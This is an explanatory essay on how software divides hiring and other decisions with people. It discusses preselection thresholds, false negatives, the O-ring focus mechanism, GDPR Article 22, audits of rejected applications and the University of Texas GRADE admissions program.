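# Algorithmic decision-making: when software frees people to judge and when it replaces their judgement

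## How a decision is divided between software and people

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to sort, score or select the people and cases that an organisation has to judge. Employers use it on job applicants, banks on borrowers, public agencies on benefit claimants and hospitals on patients. The software may be a simple rule that rejects incomplete forms, a statistical model trained on past cases or, more recently, a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that reads a CV and writes an assessment. Defenders say it relieves people of routine work so they can spend their time on judgement. Critics answer that no person ever judges the applicants the software screens out.

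Software can both free people to judge and replace their judgement in the same office. Suppose an employer has five posts to fill, 1,000 applications and 50 hours of staff time. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes, the staff can read only 200 applications. Without software, they could read the first 200 to arrive, draw lots, or spend three minutes on each of the 1,000. None of these methods gives every applicant a proper reading, so software should not be compared with an office that does.

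The case is invented, but real employers face similar numbers. *The Hire Standard* (2026), a benchmark report from the hiring-software company Greenhouse, covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies in the United States up to August 2026. Of every 1,000 applications, 75 reached a screening stage, 32 reached a first interview and 5 ended in a hire. The counts don't show whether a person or a program dropped the 925 that didn't reach screening.

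### Stages and arrangements

A hiring decision has five stages. The employer gathers information (CVs, test results, interviews), scores the applicants on it, selects some for a closer look, decides whom to hire, and reviews the decision later if someone complains or an auditor asks. Software can take over any one of these stages while people do the rest. Meyer (2024) stresses in *Doing AI* that people also choose which decisions to hand over, which data to use, and what to do with the output. But those choices set a rule for every applicant at once, and the people who make them haven't looked at any particular applicant.

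Most attempts to grade automation by stage and degree derive from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets the degree of automation vary separately for each. Its scale for choosing an action has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. A computer that narrows the options to a few is only at level three. That seems right for a pilot, who loses little when a computer drops a poor route from the list. In hiring, however, the dropped options are applicants, so automation that looks mild to the recruiter is final for most applicants.

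Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities for the employer with 1,000 applications. In the mildest, software only prepares the file. It pulls out qualifications and dates, flags missing documents and arranges each application in the same order. It may even hold the interview. In research led by Chicago Booth and reported by Fortune (2025), applicants who spoke to an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those whom human recruiters screened, and recruiters still made the decision. Preparation alone seldom saves enough time. If it cuts each reading from fifteen minutes to ten, the employer can read 300 applications in the 50 hours available, which leaves 700 unread.

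Software can also score everyone and leave the decision to a person. The staff see 1,000 names with a score beside each and may open any file. In principle the software is a supplement, which takes over part of the work on a decision while a person still evaluates the case. But staff with time for only 200 files will probably open the top 200, so the applicant ranked 640th gains little from their freedom to open hers. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that Greenhouse recommends a "human review checkpoint", where a recruiter reviews the AI's scores before anyone advances or is declined. How much this adds depends on whether the recruiter reads the application or only the score.

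Preselection turns the habit of starting at the top into a rule. The software removes 800 applications and a person chooses among the remaining 200. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) describes British graduate employers that already let automated threshold scores determine who progresses, or that watch a recorded video interview only if the candidate has met minimum criteria. The software supplements human judgement for the 200 who get through but replaces it for the other 800, whatever the organisation calls the arrangement, because no person evaluates their applications.

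Under selective automation, software decides the cases it can classify with high confidence and sends the others to people. Suppose it rejects 750 applicants with very low scores, invites 50 with very high scores to interview, and refers the 200 in between to staff. The staff still read 200 applications, but these are the uncertain cases instead of the most promising ones. No one reads the other 800 applications, as before, although 50 of those applicants now get an interview.

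Finally, software can make the whole decision. For example, it can score 1,000 applicants and send out five offers and 995 refusals, with people involved only at the review stage, if at all. European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions. Full automation is attractive in lending because an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a careful person needs several minutes for each. Meyer asks whether we should accept slower processing so that a person sees each application, and what would justify the loss of efficiency.

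### Scores, thresholds and errors

When software does more than prepare files, it usually gives each case a score, typically an estimated probability of some outcome. The employer has to choose that outcome. A computer can't measure whether someone would be good at the job, so the employer picks a stand-in, such as still being in the post after a year or having a good rating from a manager. A score can predict the stand-in very well and still be poor at predicting who would be good at the job.

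A score is calibrated if about 70% of the cases scored 70% turn out as predicted, and likewise for other values. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well, software that gives every applicant a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. A useful score also has to be high for most of the suitable applicants and low for most of the rest. The employer can hardly check calibration across all 1,000 applicants, because it sees only how the five it hires turn out.

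The threshold is the score at which the treatment of a case changes. If staff can read 200 applications, an employer using preselection sets the threshold so that 200 applications score above it. Staff hours and the number of applications therefore determine the threshold, not a view about who is good enough. If applications rise to 2,000 next year, the same staff will need a higher threshold, and they will not read some applicants they would have read this year, even though those applicants are no different.

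Any threshold produces two kinds of error. An unsuitable applicant may score above it (a false positive), or a suitable one may score below it and be screened out (a false negative). With calibrated scores, the employer can estimate the number of false negatives. If the 800 applicants below the threshold have an average score of 4%, about 32 of them would have done the job well. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false positives but increases the number of false negatives.

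Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) point out in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that when a hiring process has limited staff, false positives use up scarce evaluation time, while false negatives irreversibly remove qualified candidates. False negatives are also harder to notice, because an unsuitable applicant who gets through will often disappoint at the interview, but a suitable one who is screened out leaves no trace except a rejection email.

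Some recruiters suspect that screening software rejects suitable applicants. In a survey by the British jobs site CV-Library, summarised in HRreview's *AI hiring tools ‘risk filtering out top talent’ as recruiters raise concerns*, 27% said that strong applications were being filtered out before the interview stage. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites another survey in which only 21% of recruiters felt "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates. Both surveys record the impressions of people who mostly have not read the rejected applications, so they do not measure how many suitable applicants the software removes.

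### Two meanings of "replace"

People who worry that software will replace human judgement may mean that a worker will lose a task or a job, or that a particular applicant will no longer be judged by a person.

The loss of jobs is a more familiar worry than the loss of a human judge. Hogarth and McCartney (2026), in *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026*, surveyed more than 1,000 personnel professionals for the CIPD, their British professional body, and found that 29% of organisations had replaced some jobs with technology and automation. A Greenhouse executive told Fortune (2026) that recruiters also fear losing their jobs. Walker describes the loss of a human judge when she writes that AI-powered filters can keep an application from ever reaching a human.

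A firm can cut jobs without replacing human judgement, or the reverse. It may dismiss the clerk who scheduled its interviews while a recruiter still reads every application. Or it may keep its whole staff but buy preselection software that leaves 800 of 1,000 applications unread by a person. In the second case, the firm could truthfully say it had replaced no employees, although software had replaced their judgement on most applications.

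A similar divergence appears in *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026), an analysis of 109 million applications from January 2021 to March 2026 for Ashby, another seller of recruiting software. Hiring teams now interview 17.6 people for each technical hire, up from about 11 in 2021. Over the same period, the share of applications that lead to an interview fell from 7–8% to between 3.6% and 4.7%, depending on the type of role. Human effort per hire can therefore rise while human attention per applicant falls. The data don't show how much of this change is due to software, because Perry does not separate the applications that software turned down from those that people turned down. Perry also mentions anecdotally that layoffs had shrunk some recruiting teams.

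### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Much of the fall in that share comes from the number of applications. Perry counts about 291 per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. Another software firm, Employ, found an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before (HR Dive, 2026). In Britain, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) has the longest series. Its members received 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3 and 86 in 2022/3. The latest count, which ISE (2026) published in October, was 141.

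AI is part of the cause. LinkedIn reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) notes a widespread belief that generative AI was a major cause. But nearly half of the British increase came before 2023, when few applicants had such tools. Besides AI, Tyler cites a weak labour market, candidates who apply first and decide later whether they want the job, and employers' own efforts to widen access. Applications are also no longer rising everywhere. In Greenhouse's American data, they stayed flat between January and August 2026, and applications per hire fell from 249 to 199 as companies hired more. Several of these counts come from companies that sell tools for coping with high volumes, but the British figures come from an employers' body and also show a large rise.

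AI has also made each application less informative, and the evidence for its role is more direct here. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for work with short written proposals. Before language models spread, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in how tailored a proposal was as much as a $26 lower bid. They had reason to, because tailoring took effort and predicted who would complete the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case on one platform,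 but the mechanism would apply to most cover letters.

An employer could fall back on information about applicants that AI cannot easily embellish. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that in the limiting case it analyses, any socially optimal screening method picks essentially the same applicants as hiring based only on observable quality, which includes credentials and work history. How well this works will vary with the job. Galdin and Silbert estimate that on Freelancer.com, observable characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the platform explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

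Employers have responded with more automation and, to some extent, more people. In November, *Human Resources Director* reported on a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. In the poll, 52% said they already used structured AI interviews, and 57% of recruiters had added another human interview. The share of job seekers who had faced an AI interview rose by 13 percentage points in six months to 63%, according to Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026).

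When applicants and employers both use AI, software may be grading text that the same software wrote. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common, had several language models write their own versions, and then had each model choose between its version and the original. Most models tended to choose their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-4o, and simple countermeasures, such as an instruction to ignore where a CV came from, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Any bias that remains can put one applicant on the shortlist and leave out an equally good one who didn't use the employer's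 model.

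## The case that software frees staff for work that matters

The case for sorting software is that staff who judge many cases spend much of their limited time on work that needs little judgement, such as checking that forms are complete, chasing references and arranging interviews. If software does this work, staff can spend longer on each case that needs a decision, and people judge better when they aren't rushed. The argument only requires software to do the routine work tolerably well, not to be a good judge.

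The employer described earlier has 1,000 applications and 50 hours of staff time. If clerical work takes 20 of those hours, staff can give only 120 applications a proper 15-minute reading. Software that takes over the clerical work raises that number to 200. It can also improve the choice of which 200 to read. If staff choose at random, they will find about 20 of the 100 suitable applicants. If software chooses and misses about 32 of the suitable applicants, as in the earlier example, staff will find the other 68. Defenders can therefore fairly say that the software has put more than three times as many suitable people in front of a human judge.

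In *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*, Mills (2026) spoke to Thomas Ioele, chief executive of the staffing company TalentBridge, which uses an AI recruiter called Caroline for outreach, scheduling and initial screening. Ioele said that recruiters can use the hours they no longer spend sorting applications and coordinating diaries to have deeper conversations with candidates and advise hiring managers. He wants people to assess a candidate's motivation and long-term potential, and to draw the final conclusions. Ioele has a service to sell, and he was describing how recruiters can use the saved time rather than measuring how they have used it.

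*Can technology improve people's experience of organisational change?* (2026), a post on the UK government's Digital Trade blog, describes a restructuring at a British public body in which officials had to match a large number of staff to limited vacancies. People scored each candidate's interview and written statement. A program with fixed rules then ranked the candidates by those scores, used the preferences of vacancy holders and candidates to break ties, allocated the roles, and passed whatever it couldn't resolve to human reviewers. It cut the matching from days to seconds. When officials ran it alongside the manual method, the manual method produced several errors that the program did not. A reviewer overrode the program once, because giving one person their second choice freed a role for someone who had none. The software supplemented human judgement, since people had evaluated every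 candidate before it started. The post reports a saving in working hours but not how staff used the time.

### Which tasks go and which remain

Economists have studied when automating part of a job helps the people who do the rest. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. Demand for labour falls when machines take over people's tasks (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect). In a recruiting office, the new tasks might include auditing the software's rejections or interviewing more people for each post. But new tasks may not arrive in time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

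Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning supplies prediction, which they define as using existing data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs someone to collect the data, to act, and to weigh how good or bad each possible outcome would be. They call this weighing judgement. Prediction has value only when it informs a decision, so cheaper prediction can make the person who decides more productive. One of their examples is a pen-like device that predicts, during brain surgery, whether a patch of tissue contains cancer cells. The surgeon still decides what to cut, but removes less healthy tissue and leaves less cancer behind.

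Agrawal and colleagues' paper is less reassuring about hiring. They describe recruiting as a task of predicting which applicants will perform best in the job, and warn that personnel staff who screen CVs may find their occupation worth less because prediction is their core skill. They also note that the most common machine-made decisions are simple yes-or-no ones, such as whether to recommend a candidate for interview. Machine prediction should therefore help a manager who chooses from a shortlist, but at the screening stage it may take over the decision as well.

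Whether workers gain from losing a task also depends on how skilled the task was. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of American clerk who lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult work of reconciling accounts. Their wages rose by 39%, while their numbers fell by 32% because fewer people could do what remained. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their job, tracking and pricing stock, and kept the counting and shelving. Their wages fell by 13% and their numbers rose by 175%.

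The pattern extends beyond clerks. In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson gauged the skill each task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was, and tracked 303 occupations over the same four decades. Automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed an occupation's simpler tasks, and did the reverse where it removed the skilled ones. Bessen, Denk and Meng find a related pattern in *The Remainder Effect* (2022), which uses job advertisements to show that automation increases employers' demand for detailed skills. Both studies concern the labour market, so they can show that the remaining work became more demanding, but not that anyone judged cases better.

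The same task can be skilled work in one job and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but an editorial assistant's expertise. Sorting CVs is probably similar. When software does the sorting, a head of recruitment who would rather be interviewing loses a chore and keeps the harder work, but a junior screener may lose his most skilled task and be left sending out the emails. Defenders of sorting software nearly always have the head of recruitment in mind. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Autor calls the first kind of case "collaboration" and the second "automation". He adds that we can't distinguish the two using measures of how exposed a job is to automation.

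### The focus mechanism

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, explain why the remaining work should improve. They build on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, output depends on several essential tasks whose qualities multiply, so one botched task spoils the whole. Gans and Goldfarb give a worker a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes one over, the worker has more time for each of the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

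A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A recruiter has one unit of time for four tasks: sorting applications, reading the best ones, interviewing, and advising the hiring manager. The quality of each task equals the time she spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If she divides her time evenly, each task has a quality of 0.25 and output is 0.25⁴, or 1/256.

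Software now does the sorting at quality *a*. The recruiter has a third of her time for each of her three remaining tasks, so output becomes *a* × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or *a*/27. This is more than the previous 1/256 if *a* exceeds 27/256, about 0.105. The recruiter used to sort at a quality of 0.25. The software can sort less than half as well as she did and still raise output, because she now reads, interviews and advises better.

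If the employer instead cuts the freed quarter of her working time, each remaining task still gets 0.25 and output is *a*/64. That exceeds the old level only if *a* is greater than 0.25, so in this case software that sorts worse than the recruiter did makes the result worse.

| Quality of the software's sorting (*a*) | Output if the recruiter keeps the time (old level = 1) | Output if the employer cuts the time (old level = 1) |
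|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.37 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 4.74 | 2.00 |

When *a* is between 0.105 and 0.25, automation can raise or lower output, depending entirely on who gets the time it saves. At *a* = 0.20, the same program nearly doubles output in one office and reduces it by a fifth in another.

The result also holds for jobs with more or fewer than four tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the model for any number of tasks. Its formula implies that if software takes over one task in a two-task job, output rises once the software does that task more than half as well as the worker did. In a job of twenty tasks, the threshold is about 38%.

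An employer in this model does much better to keep the recruiter's hours than to cut them. At *a* = 0.20, cutting a quarter of the hours leaves output per paid hour only about 7% above its old level, while keeping them raises it by 90%. But this assumes that the employer can see the quality of the work and has a use for more of it. An employer sees only how the people it hires turn out, whereas the saving on wages shows up in the next month's accounts. I expect many employers to take the saving they can see, even where keeping the hours is better in the model.

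### Gans's cautions

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (July 2026), Gans says one way to read the remark is as an example of the focus mechanism. If software takes over document review, a lawyer can take more care over strategy. But Gans points out that lawyers might instead end up with less work, and that firms would then need fewer of them.

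Much depends on how a job's tasks fit together, which average exposure to AI doesn't show. Two jobs may have the same average even though the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across all of them in the other. Imas points out in a newsletter that incentives differ too. An employer will more readily spend, say, $10 million to automate a worker's only remaining task, which can save the whole wage, than to automate one of twenty. A person who only screens CVs is therefore more vulnerable than a recruiter who also interviews, negotiates and advises managers.

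Gans also warns that employers may automate several tasks at once rather than gradually, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. In the illustration, if software performs each task at a quality of 0.5, automating the first task adds about 0.015 to output, the second 0.044 and the third 0.063. If each program costs the equivalent of 0.02, the first isn't worth buying alone, but two together are, and three are better still. An employer may therefore buy sorting, reading and interviewing software as a package, even though its staff only wanted to be rid of the sorting. The incentive to buy the package can be stronger if the software passes work straight from one task to the next.

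With three tasks automated, the recruiter in the illustration gives all her time to the fourth and does it at a quality of 1. She is now more valuable to the employer than at any earlier stage, because automating this task too, with software of quality 0.5, would halve output. Gans cautions that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the employer could then replace her.

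Employers can also redesign jobs around the tasks that software leaves to staff. Gans imagines a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have radiologists both advise other doctors and supervise the AI, or it could split these tasks between two specialists. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants has a similar choice. If it has some staff monitor the software and others interview candidates, the interviewers may have more time but no longer see the applicants the software rejected.

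Gans expects focus effects in medicine, management and professional services, where judgement can remain the bottleneck, and more direct displacement in clerical work. Hiring involves both kinds of work, often done by the same person in the same week. Gans lists six questions to ask before turning a measure of exposure into a forecast. One is whether workers can use the time AI frees to do their remaining tasks better, so he treats the focus effect as something to check in each occupation.

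### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends on four premises. Staff must be able to hand over the automated part of their work without damaging the rest, and they must keep the time this saves. The extra time must improve their judgement, and the cases that most need judgement must still reach a person.

The focus mechanism multiplies the qualities of the tasks, but it assumes that the recruiter's skill at interviewing won't suffer when she stops sorting applications. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, questions this assumption because doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. Where such learning is strong, automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. A recruiter who has read hundreds of ordinary applications knows what an unusual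 one looks like. Autor raises the same worry about beginners in his slides, asking whether people can acquire judgement without the grunt work that AI increasingly does for them.

A clean handover also requires someone to know in advance which cases are routine. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* gives the example of a customer who calls about a seemingly routine bug but turns out to have a much harder problem with the account. AI handles the routine part well and the delicate part poorly, and constant handoffs between the two are expensive. Similarly, a two-year gap in an applicant's CV may mean nothing or may be the most important thing in the file, and a program that only extracts dates can't distinguish the two cases. The British restructuring avoided this problem because its rules were explicit and the program could identify the cases it had failed to resolve.

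Software may also save less time than expected. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews inside organisations, warns that a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much work the remaining cases take. Suppose software handles the simplest 80% of an agency's benefit claims, which took only 40% of staff hours. The agency has saved 40% of its staff's time, and each remaining claim takes, on average, six times as long as a simple one did. A manager who cuts staff by 80% will leave the others with far too little time for the hard cases.

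Even when software does save time, that time may not go back into the same work. *The Last Human Gate* notes that an organisation may use the saved hours to take on more projects, or assign them elsewhere. Whether staff keep those hours at all also depends on demand. Imas's newsletter describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only one worker. Cheaper screening doesn't create more vacancies, so an employer with five posts to fill may well conclude that it needs fewer recruiters. An employer that wants more careful hiring could instead keep the same recruiters and have them spend the saved time on that.

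Staff who keep the time that software saves may not spend it where it matters most. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, models workers who put extra, unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. An employer that pays by the hour can set a minimum of paid time for each task but can't stop people from spending more time on the ones they like. A recruiter who likes meeting people might use a free afternoon for longer conversations with candidates she already favours, even though a second look at the doubtful applications would do more good. In the illustration she divides her time evenly because that is best for output, but in a real office somebody has to make sure this happens.

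The premise that people question least is that more time improves judgement. In the illustration, quality rises in proportion to time, which is a generous assumption. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the software would have to sort at 65% of the recruiter's former quality before output improved, instead of 42%. If extra time made no difference, the software would have to match her former quality. An experiment by Noy and Zhang, included in Autor's slides, shows that extra time can add little. They gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. Among those who pasted in its text, the time they then spent working on it did not correlate with their grade. This was a short writing task with an early model, and judging people is different. But a recruiter might spend twice as long on a polished cover letter and learn nothing more from it, especially now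 that tailoring cover letters on Freelancer.com no longer predicts who will complete a job. Extra time seems more likely to help when it brings new information, through a second interview or a call to a former employer.

The remaining premise is that the important cases still reach a person. The O-ring model cannot test this, because it measures output and contains no applicants. In the hiring example, the staff find 68 suitable people for five posts and miss another 32. The employer may still fill every post well and lose nothing. By that measure the software has worked, and the staff have spent their time on people worth reading about. But some of those 32 may have most needed human judgement, such as an applicant with an unusual career whose merits a score could not capture. In the British restructuring, human assessors had seen every candidate before the program ran. Where software does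 the initial screening, as at TalentBridge, candidates are sure to reach a person only if someone reviews the software's assessment before it counts, and Ioele says they should know whether anyone does.

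## The case that preselection is already the decision

Critics conclude that preselection is already the decision, because software rejects most applicants at the start without a recruiter's approval. These rejections are decisions too, even if the employer can truthfully say that a recruiter approves every hire.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* that employers tend to use automated tools early, before any direct human contact. They use them mainly for graduate jobs and jobs with many applicants, where software has the most people to turn away.

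Critics mainly object that software judged the applicant instead of a person, and this objection would hold even if the software never made a mistake. They usually add that it makes many mistakes that nobody notices.

### Where the decision falls

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine the problem in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The rule is fairly easy to apply when a website refuses a loan in one step, but much harder when software and people handle different steps. Binns and Veale find five complications in such mixed processes.

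Human involvement may be adequate overall but absent for some of the people affected. An employer can show that its recruiters spend 50 hours reading applications, but they spend none of that time on the 800 people the software removed.

It may also be unclear which step is the decision. In hiring, it could be the score, the shortlist or the offer. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue for a broad reading that covers recommendations and other measures leading to a particular result for someone. They acknowledge the objection that the word "solely" in Article 22 then has little effect, because a score could count as a decision even if a person acts on it afterwards. The EU's highest court moved some way towards the broad reading in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, as did a Dutch court in a case about welfare fraud. The Dutch court held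 that submitting a risk report on someone had a significant effect on them, though not a legal one, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025).

Another question is whether the legal test should be the effects a step could have or only those it did have. Preselection could end anyone's application, but 200 of the 1,000 applicants pass it. If only actual effects count, the same program makes a significant decision about the applicants it rejects but not about those it passes, and no one can tell which rules apply to an applicant until the program has run.

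The other two complications concern what software does before a person gets involved. First, it can rule out outcomes that no one can restore later. A recruiter may read her 200 files carefully, but she can't hire someone who isn't among them. Second, if lawyers look only at the final step, they may overlook how earlier steps shaped the choices of the person who took it. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, calls this last complication perhaps the most significant.

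Early sorting can matter even when officials still handle the cases. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers then scrutinised some applicants more closely than others. When campaigners challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool before the court heard the case.

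Palmiotto also describes ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, under which software can approve an application but only a person can refuse one. This design suits a scheme that can approve nearly everyone. An employer with 50 posts and 1,000 applicants has to refuse 950 of them, so under the same rule its staff would have to read almost all the applications.

### How many people have no reader

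Suppose the employer in the earlier examples has 50 posts instead of five, with the same 1,000 applications and 50 hours of staff time, and that 100 of the applicants are suitable. Software passes 200 applications, including 70 from suitable people. Staff read these 200 properly and recognise 90% of the suitable applicants, so they find 63. They make offers to 50 of them.

| What happened to the application | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
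|---|---|---|---|
| Software screened it out | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Staff read it and made no offer | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Staff read it and made an offer | 50 | 0 | 50 |

No person read 800 (84%) of the 950 rejected applications. Most of those 800 applicants were unsuitable, and a careful reader would have turned them down as well. But the software screened out 30 suitable people, more than half of the 50 suitable applicants who got no offer. Staff failed to recognise only seven of the other 20 as suitable. They recognised the remaining 13 but had no post for them.

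Defenders of preselection reply that the staff can't read 1,000 applications properly in 50 hours. If they read everything, they have three minutes for each application. This hurried reading does better than preselection only if it finds more than 63 of the 100 suitable people and also keeps out the unsuitable ones. If the staff wrongly approve one in ten of the 900 unsuitable applicants, the shortlist will contain 90 of them, probably more than the number of suitable people on it.

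Staff could instead skim all 1,000 applications and then read the best ones properly. At one minute each, the skim takes almost 17 hours and leaves time to read 133 properly. The software included 70 suitable people in its 200 places, so to match it, the skim would have to include 70 in only 133. An experienced recruiter might manage this for a job that requires a rare licence, but it seems much harder for a graduate scheme where most CVs look alike. Only field experiments on hiring can show which method finds more suitable people in practice.

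This is a good reply to the complaint about mistakes, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody read 800 people's applications. A critic could accept that hurried reading finds only 55 suitable people and still prefer it, because every applicant would get three minutes of someone's attention. In this example, 55 would be enough to fill the 50 posts. The main drawback for the employer would be the extra interviews needed to separate those 55 from the unsuitable people on the shortlist.

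### Auditing the rejected files

An employer can check its rejections by having a reviewer read a random sample of them. In the example, 30 of the 800 rejected applicants are suitable, so a sample of 40 files contains 1.5 suitable people on average. About one sample in five contains none, and the reviewer then finds no mistakes even though the software has rejected 30% of the suitable applicants.

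Finding one suitable person wouldn't tell the employer much more, because the chance of finding exactly one is roughly a third whether the software has wrongly screened out 10 people or 30. A sample of 40 is more useful for detecting software that doesn't work at all. If the software had picked its 200 applications at random, about 80 of the rejected applicants would be suitable, and the sample would contain four of them on average. Fewer than one in ten such samples would contain only one suitable applicant or none.

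Even this small audit takes ten hours, a fifth of the staff's time. If the staff take those hours from reading the shortlist, they will leave 40 of its 200 applications unread. If those 40 are typical, about 14 will come from suitable people, so the employer would lose many more suitable applicants than the audit recovers.

Larger audits are more informative, but a sample of 400 files would take 100 hours, twice the time the employer has for the whole round. The employer could instead combine small audits from ten rounds, provided that the software stays the same, which it may not. The recruitment-software company Talenteria (2026) releases a new version about once a month, so audits from ten rounds could easily cover several versions.

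An auditor could also concentrate on files just below the threshold, where suitable people are likely to be more common. This would help the employer decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it wouldn't help an applicant with an unusual career whose score was close to zero.

### GRADE and the four-minute check

From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a program called GRADE to score applicants to its PhD course. A member of the admissions committee looked at every file rather than a sample, including those with the lowest scores. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013), a paper by the program's developers, describes the process.

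In the early 1990s, when the department received about 200 PhD applications a year, it began assigning at least two reviewers to every file. By 2013 it had 588 applications. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the traditional process would have taken about 549 hours of reviewers' time.

GRADE learned from the committee's decisions on 1,467 applications between 2009 and 2012. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each piece of information and turns the weighted total into a probability. The program calculated the probability that the committee would admit an applicant and converted it into a score from 0 to 5, like those the reviewers gave.

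Grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and the vocabulary of the recommendation letters counted for a lot. Words such as "best" and "research" predicted admission, while "good" and "class" predicted rejection. The developers left out the applicants' statements of purpose because these didn't improve the predictions. The program also had no information about publications or awards.

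GRADE therefore estimated what the committee would decide, rather than who would become a good researcher. If past committees had undervalued some kind of applicant, the program would tend to score those applicants too low as well.

In 2013 GRADE classed 27 applicants as likely admissions, 148 as possible ones and 413 as likely rejections. Committee members had to do a full review, which took about 20 minutes, only for the 148 in the middle. For the rest, they were told to check the program's score, partly by looking for useful information it lacked, such as publications, awards, the reputation of the letter writers, or a letter whose text the software couldn't extract. They had to do a full review and enter their own score only if they disagreed with GRADE's.

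A check took about a fifth as long as a full review, so roughly four minutes. The committee then sorted the applications again, using GRADE's scores for those without human scores. It reviewed 103 applications a second time, mostly borderline ones, and settled the final list at a meeting.

Of the 588 files, 362 needed only a check. Compared with 2011, the committee needed 71% fewer full reviews per applicant, and Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that total reviewing time fell by at least 74%, to 145 hours.

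One can read this as software supporting human judgement. Every applicant with a low score had a human reader who could overturn it and who was looking for what the program couldn't take into account. The readers don't seem to have approved everything automatically, since 78 of the 440 files at the top and bottom needed more than a check. Scores differed most for applicants whom GRADE rated very low and reviewers rated middling. Some committee members also ignored their instructions and wrote 150 extra reviews, none of which affected the outcome.

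Another reading is that the software made the decision and a person signed it off. The reader's task was to check a score, not to form an opinion of an applicant. The program's answer stood unless someone wrote a full review. A reader who agreed didn't have to enter a score, so a careful four-minute check and a ten-second glance could look the same afterwards. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that knowing the algorithm had turned someone down would "inevitably bias the way you look at it".

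The accuracy figures don't show which interpretation is right. GRADE could identify about half of the applicants the committee rejected in 2013 while wrongly rejecting almost none of those the committee admitted. But the reviewers had seen the program's scores that year, so GRADE's influence on them may explain some of the agreement. And when a reviewer agreed with GRADE during a check, the analysis treated the reviewer's score as identical to the program's. The 2012 trial was a cleaner test because reviewers didn't see the scores, but the paper gives detailed accuracy results only for 2013.

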